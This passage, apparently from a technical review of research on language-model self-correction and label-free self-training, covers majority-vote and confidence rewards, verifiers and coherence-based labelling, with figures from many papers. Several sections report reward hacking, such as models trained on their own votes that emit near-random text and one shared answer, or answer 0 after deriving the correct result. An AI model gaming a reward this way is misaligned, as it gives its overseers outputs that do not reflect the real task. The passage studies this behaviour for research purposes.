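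Huang and colleagues found two other flaws in earlier work. One study had given the model a poor first prompt and put fuller instructions in the request for revision. When they moved those instructions to the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8% on a constrained writing task, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. Another study had attributed gains to debate between copies of a model, but a majority vote over the same number of answers produced larger gains.

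### Finding a mistake and fixing it

A model may fail to correct itself because it can't find its mistake or because it can't fix it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested these abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions from PaLM 2, a Google model, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of the solutions.

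Tyen and colleagues then supplied the location of each mistake. A program cut the solution off just before the mistake, had PaLM 2 retry that step up to eight times until it wrote something different, and let it finish from there. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers and turned at most 11% of the right ones wrong, although there were only 45 to 88 right answers per task. Going back to a random step instead corrected 5% to 22% of the wrong answers, so part of the benefit came from trying again.

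The true location of a mistake is outside information, which a model working alone doesn't have. In simulations, correction fixed more answers than it spoiled on most tasks once the program located 60% to 70% of mistakes correctly. A small classifier that Tyen and colleagues trained to find mistakes never located more than 38% of them correctly.

A model can correct an answer without noticing what went wrong, by solving the problem afresh. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%. The most accurate model in the comparison, from DeepSeek, corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%, perhaps because the few it made were the hardest. When the Claude model used its own guess at the error's location, its correction rate fell to 12.8%. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) finds that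 models, especially larger ones, locate their errors better when they write their reasoning as separate steps. But they are still poor at deciding whether an answer contains an error, so self-correction can introduce more errors than it fixes.

### Training models to correct themselves

These early experiments relied on prompting alone. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained models to correct their own answers. Before training, asking Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers lowered its accuracy on competition mathematics from 52.6% to 41.4%.

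Kumar and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on those of its own revisions that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Revision then lowered accuracy by 14.2 points, compared with 11.2 before the fine-tuning, because the model had not learned when to leave an answer alone. When they added examples in which the first and revised answers were both right, the loss disappeared, but the model corrected very few wrong answers, and in another variant it corrected none. Training on a fixed set of old mistakes also made the model better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting the new ones it made.

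SCoRe trains a model to correct its own answers, using reinforcement learning on attempts the model generates during training. The first stage rewards a correct second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the original model would have written. This discourages the model from improving only its first answer and then repeating it. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first.

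After this training, revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points. The model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from about 10%. The share of all problems on which it changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, and this drop accounts for most of the 15.6-point improvement over the untrained model.

Kumar and colleagues trained a model on answers it wrote itself, and they describe this data as entirely self-generated. But a program computed the reward by comparing the model's answers with reference answers, which are an outside source of truth. The reference answers shaped how the model learned to revise, even though it doesn't have them when someone uses it.

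Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and can notice a mistake and backtrack along the way. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. A model that has already corrected itself while reasoning may gain little from a separate review. In Zhang's tests, Phi-4-reasoning-plus first solved 1,220 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (92.5%). Revision corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 correct ones wrong, though about half of the first attempts had hit a length limit before the model finished its reasoning. A distilled DeepSeek reasoning model that started lower, at 79.5%, gained 6.5 percentage points from revision.

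### Self-trained verifiers

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, train a verifier to review a generator's solutions. The verifier either accepts a solution or rejects it with comments so the generator can try again. When the verifier was untrained, the scores it gave rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat.

One way to train a better verifier is to give a copy of the same model the reference solution. The copy can then compare an attempt with a correct solution, which should be easier than finding the flaw unaided. The verifier sees only the attempt and learns to give the same verdicts and comments as the copy would. It also earns a reward when its verdict agrees with the known answer. After training, it works without reference solutions.

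Wu and Raghunathan tested this with Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems that the model rarely or never solved. On the "hard" set, which it solved less than 20% of the time, up to 20 rounds gave 27.4% accuracy with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On the hardest science questions, accuracy was 1.5% without review, 2.1% with untrained review and 21.0% with the trained verifier. A model about 30 times larger scored 8.0% without review.

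The method assumes that the reference solution makes the informed copy a better reviewer. However, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) finds that models struggle to locate mistakes even when given the reference solution. An unreliable copy can still be a useful teacher, as long as it is better than the verifier it trains.

In a further experiment, Wu and Raghunathan trained the generator inside the loop, with the model reviewing its own work without reference solutions. Its accuracy on first attempts rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, close to the 31.2% reached with the trained verifier. Wu and Raghunathan list this run as "not using oracle solutions", but the reward still depended on whether the final answer matched the known one. The experiment therefore shows that a model can improve without worked solutions or expert comments, but it doesn't show that a model can improve without an outside source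 of truth.

### Measurements on newer models

As of 2026, the clearest gains from unaided revision have come on tasks where answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on satisfiability problems, which ask for true or false values that make every clause of a logical formula true. Finding the values can be very hard, but a model can check a proposed solution clause by clause. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

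Results were weaker where checking was harder. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed a wrong answer to the right one on 10.6% of the questions and a right answer to a wrong one on 9.3%. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other uses of the same computing time, so some of the gains may come from extra thinking rather than from spotting errors.

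Zhang's survey of 29 open-weight models is less favourable to revision, which lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on the yes/no reading questions. More forceful instructions to switch answers added more harmful revisions than helpful ones. Zhang also used labelled examples of helpful and harmful revisions to train a selector that decides from the first answer whether to revise. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the selector raised it to 86.0%.

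Some responses count as self-corrections only because the grading program couldn't read the first answer. Suppose the bridge model reasons its way to 1934 but runs out of space before it states a final answer. The grading program marks the response wrong. If the second response is shorter and ends with "1934", the program records a correction. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) therefore separate changes between two readable answers from changes in whether the program can read an answer. Where a meaningful share of answers was unreadable, changes in readability had the larger effect. In a small test of two much larger models, revision raised scores by up to 27.5 points, but changes between readable answers contributed nothing. Readability may also explain part of Llama-3.1-8B's gain in Zhang's survey, from 17.4% to 43.0% on school mathematics, since Zhang also counts unreadable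 answers as wrong.

Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) report the newest test in *SIRIS*, covering thirteen frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra. Each model chooses among four designs for a system that runs language models, using a simulator in which the researchers have altered one calculation. The altered simulator still recommends the best design in only half the problems. After choosing, the model reviews its choice and names any flaw in the simulator that it thinks matters.

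The review led GPT-5.6 Sol to correct 31 choices and make 10 new errors, a gain of 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 new errors, a gain of one point. In about a quarter of the responses that identified the altered calculation, the model still chose the wrong design, because it also had to judge whether the flaw affected the choice.

These gains don't show that rethinking alone helped. The models received no new files between the two turns, but they could open files they had skipped in the first. GPT-5.6 Sol read the altered code in 4% of first turns and had read it by the end of 80% of conversations. Hwang and colleagues also ran no comparison with the same amount of extra computation, so they say they can't tell how well these models correct themselves in general.

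### The variance inequality

Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, gives a mathematical account of why self-correction often fails. The paper divides a self-improving system into a generator that produces outputs, a verifier that scores them and an updater that changes the system based on the scores. The system's state includes both its weights and the text it is working from, so Chojecki applies the analysis to revision as well as training.

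Think of the system's true ability as height on a hill, and let g be the uphill direction, with a length equal to the slope. The system can't see g. It takes a step of size η along

ρg + generator noise + verifier noise,

where ρ measures how well the verifier's scores agree with true ability. On average, the step gains ηρ|g|² by going uphill. But the hill curves, so a long or erratic step may overshoot. If L is the maximum curvature, the average loss from overshooting is at most ηL/2 times η times the average squared length of the direction above. If the two noises are independent, with average squared sizes σ_G² and σ_V², the system improves on average whenever

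ρ|g|² > (ηL/2)(ρ²|g|² + σ_G² + σ_V²).

Suppose ρ, |g| and L all equal 1, the step size is 0.1, and both noises have an average squared size of 10. The right side is 0.05 × 21 = 1.05, so the condition fails. With a perfect verifier, the right side would be 0.05 × 11 = 0.55, and the condition would hold. Chojecki argues that a model that just asks itself "Is this correct?" brings the same noise to judging as to answering, so it typically fails the condition. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, which reports no new experiments, also attributes failed self-correction to using one system as both generator and monitor.

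But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a system that fails it may still improve, for example because the hill curves less than the maximum allows. Chojecki also proves that as long as ρ is positive, a small enough step meets the condition. In the example, halving the step size lowers the right side to 0.525, even though the model still judges itself. With a small enough step, noise slows improvement but doesn't prevent it. The satisfiability problems also show that using one model for both tasks doesn't make the noise equal. The small-step assumption fits gradual training better than revision, where an answer changes from 1932 to 1934 in one step.

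The theorem assumes that the verifier's systematic bias is negligible and that its noise is unrelated to the generator's. These assumptions are least plausible when a model judges itself. If the bridge model approves "1932" for the same reason it wrote "1932", its error is a bias, and smaller steps won't remove it. Chojecki shows that averaging ten judges with independent errors cuts the verifier's noise to a tenth, but ten copies of the bridge model would tend to approve the same wrong year.

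## Training on a model's own votes and confidence

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every answer, but many questions have no recorded correct answer. Some developers therefore use an intrinsic reward, computed only from the model's own outputs, such as how often its answers agree or how confident it is. Unlike asking a model to revise an answer, training on an intrinsic reward changes the model's weights, so errors can build up from one update to the next.

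### Votes and confidence as rewards

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), introduced the best-known version. Their program draws 64 answers to a question and treats the most common one as if it were correct. The reward for an answer y is

r(y) = 1 if y agrees with the most common answer, and 0 otherwise.

Other methods skip the vote and use the model's probabilities directly. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare the main ones. Write p(t) for the model's distribution over the token at position t, T for the number of tokens in the answer, and U for the distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The rewards are then:

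- self-certainty, (1/T) Σ KL(U‖p(t)), which is high when the model's distributions are far from uniform;
- token-level entropy, −(1/T) Σ H(p(t)), which is high when the model has little uncertainty at each position;
- trajectory-level entropy, the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer;
- probability, the product of those tokens' probabilities.

The bridge model favours 1932 over 1934, so under the last reward the wrong year scores higher. All these methods rely on right answers being the ones a model gives most often or most confidently. (A related method, internal coherence maximization, compares a model's judgments on different questions instead.)

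### When a majority is more reliable than one answer

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when a majority does better than its members. Suppose an odd number N of voters choose between two answers, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to samples from a language model. The majority is right with probability

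Σ C(N,k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, with the sum running from k = (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of N. Five voters who are each right 60% of the time have a correct majority 68% of the time, and 101 such voters have one about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the figures are 32% and 2%. And if five voters share all their errors, so that they are always right or wrong together, their majority is no better than any one of them.

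Repeated samples from a model are independent draws as long as the question and the weights stay the same, but the chance of a right answer varies between questions. Voting helps a model that has a 60% chance of being right on every question, but it changes nothing for a model that always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong, even though both are right 60% of the time overall.

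*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the error due to limited sampling from the error due to the model favouring a wrong answer. With two possible answers and m samples, the chance that the sampled majority differs from the model's favoured answer is at most exp(−2m(p − ½)²), where p is the probability the model gives that answer, so more samples soon make the sampling error negligible. But when the model favours the wrong answer, more samples only make the wrong result more certain. Nobody can generally identify these questions without outside supervision, because a decisive wrong majority looks the same as a decisive right one.

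When there are more than two answers, the most common one can win with less than half the votes. A vote among 64 of the bridge model's answers picks 1932 about two-thirds of the time, and a vote among 1,000 picks it about 96% of the time.

### Why training strengthens the leading answer

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. If Q is the reference and R the new model, training tries to maximise

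E[r(y)] − β KL(R‖Q),

where the average is over answers from R, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible R is

R*(y) = Q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute R* into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(R‖R*). The first term doesn't depend on R, and the second is largest, at zero, when R equals R*.

With a majority-vote reward, exp(r/β) is e^(1/β) for the most common answer and 1 for every other. One fully optimised round therefore multiplies the most common answer's odds, q/(1 − q), by e^(1/β), where q is its probability before the round. Suppose β = 1 and the most common answer is 1932, but the correct year is 1934. Over three rounds, the probability of 1932 rises from 40% to about 64%, 83% and 93%, while the probability of 1934 falls from 35% to about 21%, 10% and 4%. If the two starting probabilities had been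 swapped, the same three rounds would have raised the probability of the correct answer to about 93%.

The increases compound only if each round uses the current model as its reference. If the developer kept the original model as the reference and the penalty at β = 1, the probability of 1932 would stop at 64%. Developers usually set a much weaker penalty. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a coefficient of 0.001. With that coefficient, one fully optimised round would raise the probability of 1932 to almost 100%. Real training takes only one gradient step before the next vote, so the probability rises more gradually.

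He and colleagues conclude that the model ends up giving only the initial majority answer, provided that this answer stays in the majority and training keeps raising its probability. They extend this result to the confidence rewards and call the general effect sharpening, because it concentrates probability on answers the model already favoured. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reported a similar result for votes.

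### Early gains and later collapse

Sharpening can be very useful when a model's most common answers are mostly right. Zuo and colleagues trained models on a test's questions, without the answers, and then gave them the same test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of mathematics problems. A single answer from the trained model was right more often than the most common of 64 answers from the original, so the training did more than sharpen the model's answers to each question separately.

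The method worked less well where the model had less prior knowledge. The same model's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version gained 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 17 on the hardest. Its average solution to the easiest problems shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, so part of the gain on those problems may come from solutions no longer being cut off at the 3,072-token limit.

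When a model trains on its own votes for longer and on more problems, its accuracy eventually falls. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with the true answers. Early in training, votes matched or beat true answers on three competition tests. After that, the vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell, which is reward hacking. They also varied four training settings across five kinds of intrinsic reward and found that the settings mostly affected when accuracy collapsed. Even when they combined the most stable settings, accuracy collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

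Shafayat and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its performance on the DAPO problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance of a model trained on true answers. The model then began to produce almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. They point out that this strategy is optimal because identical answers always match each other.

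*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model after 846 steps of training on its own votes. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel, and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward. The model could evidently still do the science, but the reward did not depend on whether it reported the result.

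This kind of collapse happens within one training run, not over generations of models as model collapse does.

To see what happens to individual questions, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. The model's most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had started with.

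### How the failures differ

Majority voting and self-certainty degraded most slowly in the tests by He and colleagues. A vote depends only on the final answer, so a model can't raise its reward by changing the wording of its reasoning.

The probability reward made answers too short because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a ten-token answer scores 0.90 and a hundred-token answer scores 0.37. The two entropy rewards led to repetition instead. Since they average over all tokens, a model can raise its score by padding an answer with predictable text.

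The timing of the collapse depended on the model. Under majority voting, a Qwen model that had already been trained on solutions from a stronger reasoning model kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Almost all rewards were wrong by step 200 for a related model without that training, and by step 40 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. He and colleagues propose using the collapse step to choose a model for such training, as a method that takes little computation. They list it as requiring no true answers, but finding the collapse step does require them, because it is defined as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards match the true ones.

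Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. One is to stop training early, using true answers to 1% of the problems to find when performance peaks. This needs an outside source, but only a small one. Another is to let the original model vote once and keep those labels fixed, which made training much more stable with about the same performance. They also trained on only the easiest third of the problems, which they could select by how often the model's answers agreed. This kept accuracy from collapsing over three passes and brought it close to that of a model trained on true answers to the full set.

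*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and how checking the votes with an external tool can correct the error. Program tests can also supply the whole reward.

A model may also do better when trained on its explicit judgments than on its confidence. He and colleagues tested this on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression with a given value, which are hard to solve but easy to check. The model judged each of its own solutions right or wrong. Around step 200 the judgments became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but they then recovered, and its true performance kept improving throughout. A version already trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to over 80%. As with the satisfiability problems, the model could easily check its answers, which it could not do if asked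 for a fact such as the date of a bridge.

### Small datasets

Training on a model's own votes is much less likely to collapse when the training set is small. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and those with 512 or more collapsed. Test-time training often uses few enough problems to stay stable. When they trained on the 40 problems of one competition test, accuracy rose and stayed up, both on that test and on another.

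Part of the reason is that the size of an update depends on how far each answer's reward differs from the average for that question. Once all the answers to a question agree, their rewards are equal and the question stops changing the model. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a small set of questions soon reaches this point, while a large one keeps supplying questions where the model's answers don't yet fully agree. In experiments by He and colleagues, a model trained on 32 problems moved only about half as far from the original as one trained on 512, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

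A more extreme test used 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps of training, the votes on these problems were wrong every time, yet the model improved on two competition tests. The training was safe only in that it did not damage the model's general ability, because it also moved the model towards agreeing on wrong answers to the 32 problems.

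### Why wrong votes can help

A model can improve even when its training rewards wrong answers. One explanation, from Zuo and colleagues, is that many answers get the right reward even when the voted answer is wrong. At the start of their AIME training, only 37% of the voted answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the voted answer and correctly earned nothing. In the bridge example, if the vote picks 1932, an answer of 1929 correctly earns nothing. But 1932 is also wrong and earns the reward, so training on that question still pushes the model toward a wrong answer.

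*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a fuller explanation. Each update combines the changes from a whole batch of problems and applies them to the same weights. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution made up less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The effect of errors therefore depends on whether they add up across problems. Suppose each of 100 problems contributes a useful change of size 1 in a common direction and an error of size 1 in a direction of its own. The useful changes add up to 100, but the errors mostly cancel and add up to only about 10.

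They tested this by comparing the updates that different rewards would produce from the same answers. They compared each update with the one from true answers using the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine stayed at about 1 when they reversed 20% of the true rewards at random, but fell to 0.29 when they chose the same share by a rule based on answer length. When they reversed 31% by that rule, the update pointed away from the right direction. Majority votes scored about 1 on all five models tested, because their errors were as unrelated to one another as random ones. The self-certainty reward scored 0.90 on the model where they compared all these rewards, because it favours confident answers on every problem.

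A model can learn to solve a problem by training on its own votes on other problems. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the original model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 updates on votes for other problems, its majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation in the samples would produce.

True answers still gave better results in the end. Over the same 20 updates, the share of MATH-500 problems where the majority answer was correct rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to do worst where a model makes the same mistake on many problems. If the bridge model always gave the year builders finished the steelwork, for example, its errors on different bridges would reinforce one another. Their training runs were short and used a single Qwen model, and they note that Qwen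 models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

### How problems pull one another towards the same answer

Sharpening one question at a time doesn't explain why a model should give the same answer to every question, or why this happens only with many problems. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains both by the weights that the problems share. In Ding's simplified model, each problem has two possible answers, and the log-odds of the first answer to problem i are

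z(i) = u(i) + λv.

The parameter u(i) affects only problem i, while v shifts the answers to all problems the same way, like a general preference for answering 0. The strength of this coupling is λ.

If the first answer has probability p and the program takes votes among three samples, the average push on the log-odds is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so each problem moves towards the answer it already favours. With N problems, the log-odds of each one change at a rate proportional to

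F(i)/N + λ² × (the average of F over all problems).

The first term is a problem's own sharpening, which slows as N grows because each problem gets only 1/N of the training. The second comes from the shared parameter, which all the problems update. If the problems are split evenly between the two answers, these updates cancel. But sampling noise soon creates a slight imbalance, which grows as long as the problems' leading answers are below about 79%.

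The result is a race. If the problems become confident first, each keeps its own answer. If the shared shift grows large first, it flips the minority, and all the problems end with the same answer. More problems slow the sharpening but not the shared shift, so collapse sets in above a critical number of about

2.6 / (λ² ln(F*/F₀)).

Here F₀ is the initial strength of the push, F* is its maximum, about 0.096, and Ding obtained the 2.6 from simulations. With λ = 0.1 and leading answers that start at 62%, F₀ is 0.058 and the formula gives about 500 problems, compared with 536 in the simulations. If all the leading answers start above 79%, a small imbalance shrinks, and the simplified model doesn't collapse with any number of problems.

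Sharing weights can also protect against collapse. Practice on one problem may strengthen whatever answer the model already favours on each of the others, as when it learns a method that applies to them all. If this second coupling has strength μ, the critical number becomes

1 / (λ² ln(F*/F₀)/2.6 − μ²).

In the example, the denominator reaches zero when μ is about 0.044. Above that value, no number of problems causes a collapse, because adding problems also speeds up the sharpening. More data is then safe in the sense that different problems keep different answers, but this protects wrong answers as much as right ones.

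Ding tested the theory on a small neural network that learned to pick which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A design that cancelled the shared direction never collapsed, and restoring that direction caused collapse again. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the numerical predictions were much less reliable. In one setting where the theory predicted almost no risk, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. A bonus for balancing the two answers stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to chance. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

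This can be reconciled with the finding that errors from different problems cancel, because Wilson and colleagues followed the cancellation for only 20 updates. They also found that the errors of successive updates tended slightly to point the same way, so they accumulated a little faster than random errors would. Over a longer run, Ding's model would amplify a small shared error of this kind.

### Loops that write their own questions

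Some systems generate the questions as well as the answers. In R-Zero, a questioner model writes problems for a solver model. The questioner's reward is 1 − 2|s − ½|, minus a penalty for repetitive questions, where s is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common one. The reward is highest when half the answers match, which favours problems at the edge of the solver's ability. The solver then trains on its most common answer to each problem.

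Wang and colleagues, who derived the "Generative Containment" limit on such loops, ran six self-improvement methods for 15 rounds each. In every case accuracy rose, levelled off and then declined. To detect saturation early, they train a small language model on the text from one round and compare its average loss on that text with its loss on the next round's:

C = loss on the new round − loss on the old round.

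If the small model has learned the old round's distribution exactly, C equals KL(new‖old) + H(new) − H(old), by the same expected-loss formula that applies to a model copying its predecessor. C is zero when the two rounds have the same distribution. In all six methods, C fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that level raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than one percentage point below what stopping at the best time would have achieved.

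Unlike early stopping with a labelled test set, this rule doesn't require correct answers. But C measures novelty rather than truth, so a loop that kept producing new kinds of nonsense would also get a high score.

Wang and colleagues suggest adding outside samples once a loop has saturated. They searched public collections of mathematics problems for new ones similar to those the model seemed to get wrong. Adding these raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 53.6% to 55.7%. They took only the questions, and the model still wrote and checked the answers itself. In Schaul's terms, the outside material improved the loop's coverage, but its feedback remained internal.

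A question can supply facts even without an answer. For example, someone who asks how old a bridge was in 1990, given that it opened in 1934, adds the opening year to the training loop.

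## Consistency among a model's judgments as a substitute for labels

A majority vote can settle on 1932 even if that year conflicts with the model's answers about when construction of the bridge began. Comparing judgments on different questions could expose the error. A method that makes such comparisons provides the strongest evidence that internal checks can suffice.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) assume that a pretrained model has already learned concepts such as truth, mathematical correctness and helpfulness. Labels then mainly show which concept the developer wants, which may take very little information, since picking one concept out of a thousand takes only ten bits. They argue that a model can often find the right concept without labels by searching for the set of judgments that fits together best. This would help most on tasks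 that people judge badly, where human labels would teach the model human mistakes.

### How internal coherence maximization labels data

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) takes a set of unlabelled claims and marks each one True or False. It scores a labelling D by

U(D) = α P(D) − I(D).

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels, Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims), where yᵢ is the label on claim xᵢ. To compute each term, a program puts the other claims and their labels into the pretrained model's prompt and reads off the probability the model gives yᵢ. I(D) counts contradictions under a simple rule people supply, such as that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right. The weight α starts at 50.

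Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (small programs that check code) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, as do claims 3 and 4. The table scores four labellings, using invented probabilities.

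| Labels on claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 90% | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 60% | 0 | −102 |
| False, True, True, False | 20% | 0 | −322 |
| True, True, True, True | 95% | 4 | −14 |

The labelling that fits the ordinary meaning of "harmless" scores higher than its exact reverse, and the one that judges honesty and code by opposite standards scores much lower. But marking everything True scores highest, because a label that never varies is easy to predict and the penalty for two contradictory pairs, each counted in both orders, is too small to offset that advantage. ICM therefore also repairs contradictions directly during its search.

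Nobody could try all the labellings of 2,000 claims, so the search builds one up gradually. It typically starts with eight random labels and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a claim, which may already have a label.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and choose the one with the highest score.
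4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

Suppose the random start marked claim 1 True, and the search has since marked claim 4 True. It now picks claim 2 and marks it True, which contradicts claim 1. The two labels must differ, and marking claim 1 False and claim 2 True fits better with claim 4 than the reverse, so the search corrects its initial mistake. Step 4 sometimes keeps a worse labelling, which helps the search avoid getting stuck when no single change would improve the score. With the settings Wen and colleagues used, a change that lowers the score by 5 points is kept 61% of the time at the first iteration and 2% at the thousandth.

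### Results close to those of true labels

Wen and colleagues then had pretrained Llama models learn from about 2,000 of these labels per task. For author gender, they put the labels in the prompt as examples. The table shows the models' accuracy, in per cent, after learning from these labels, from the datasets' own labels, and from labels by GPT-4o, a commercial model.

| Task | ICM labels | Dataset's labels | GPT-4o's labels |
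|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

Each Alpaca label came from a single annotator, and annotators' errors may explain why ICM did better. Human judgment would have limited the model most clearly on author gender, where five people whom Wen and colleagues recruited were right only 60% of the time, compared with 80% for ICM.

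ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels match the model's understanding of the task. If so, the remaining errors in the labels are probably the ones the model is least able to detect.

In their largest experiment, Wen and colleagues had a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They used these labels to train a reward model, which predicts preferences and scores outputs, then used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code, where the human labels may have been of higher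 quality.

The scores for both assistants came from a third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, rather than from people. When Wen and colleagues tested the first two reward models directly, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. On two difficult test sets it reached 66%, while most of the others were close to chance.

### How much of the gain needs coherence

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods come close to ICM. Showing a model a few examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about which claims are true, so most of this gain must come from showing the model what the task is and how to answer.

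Combining two parts of ICM recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. The model's predictions in one round became the examples for the next, and a program removed contradictions along the way. This took minutes, compared with hours for ICM.

These methods fell behind training on true labels when Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000. The extra data raised accuracy by about another 10 percentage points with true labels. The label-free methods gained less, usually nothing, or their accuracy collapsed to between 50% and 55%, close to guessing. As with majority votes, labelling the data once and keeping those labels fixed prevented the collapse, but the extra data brought little benefit. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large training runs teach a model something new, while small ones mostly bring out what it already knows.

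They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and the original settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled 256 examples. A developer without true labels would not have known when to stop.

### Coherence as regularization

If no new information enters, something must explain the improvement. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, propose that the supervision was already in the pretrained model. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability:

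χ = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Here the model predicts each answer from only the earlier ones, whereas in ICM it predicts each label from all the others. Qiu and colleagues show that when two copies of a model debate, each revising its argument in reply to the other's, they also search for answers that are coherent in this sense.

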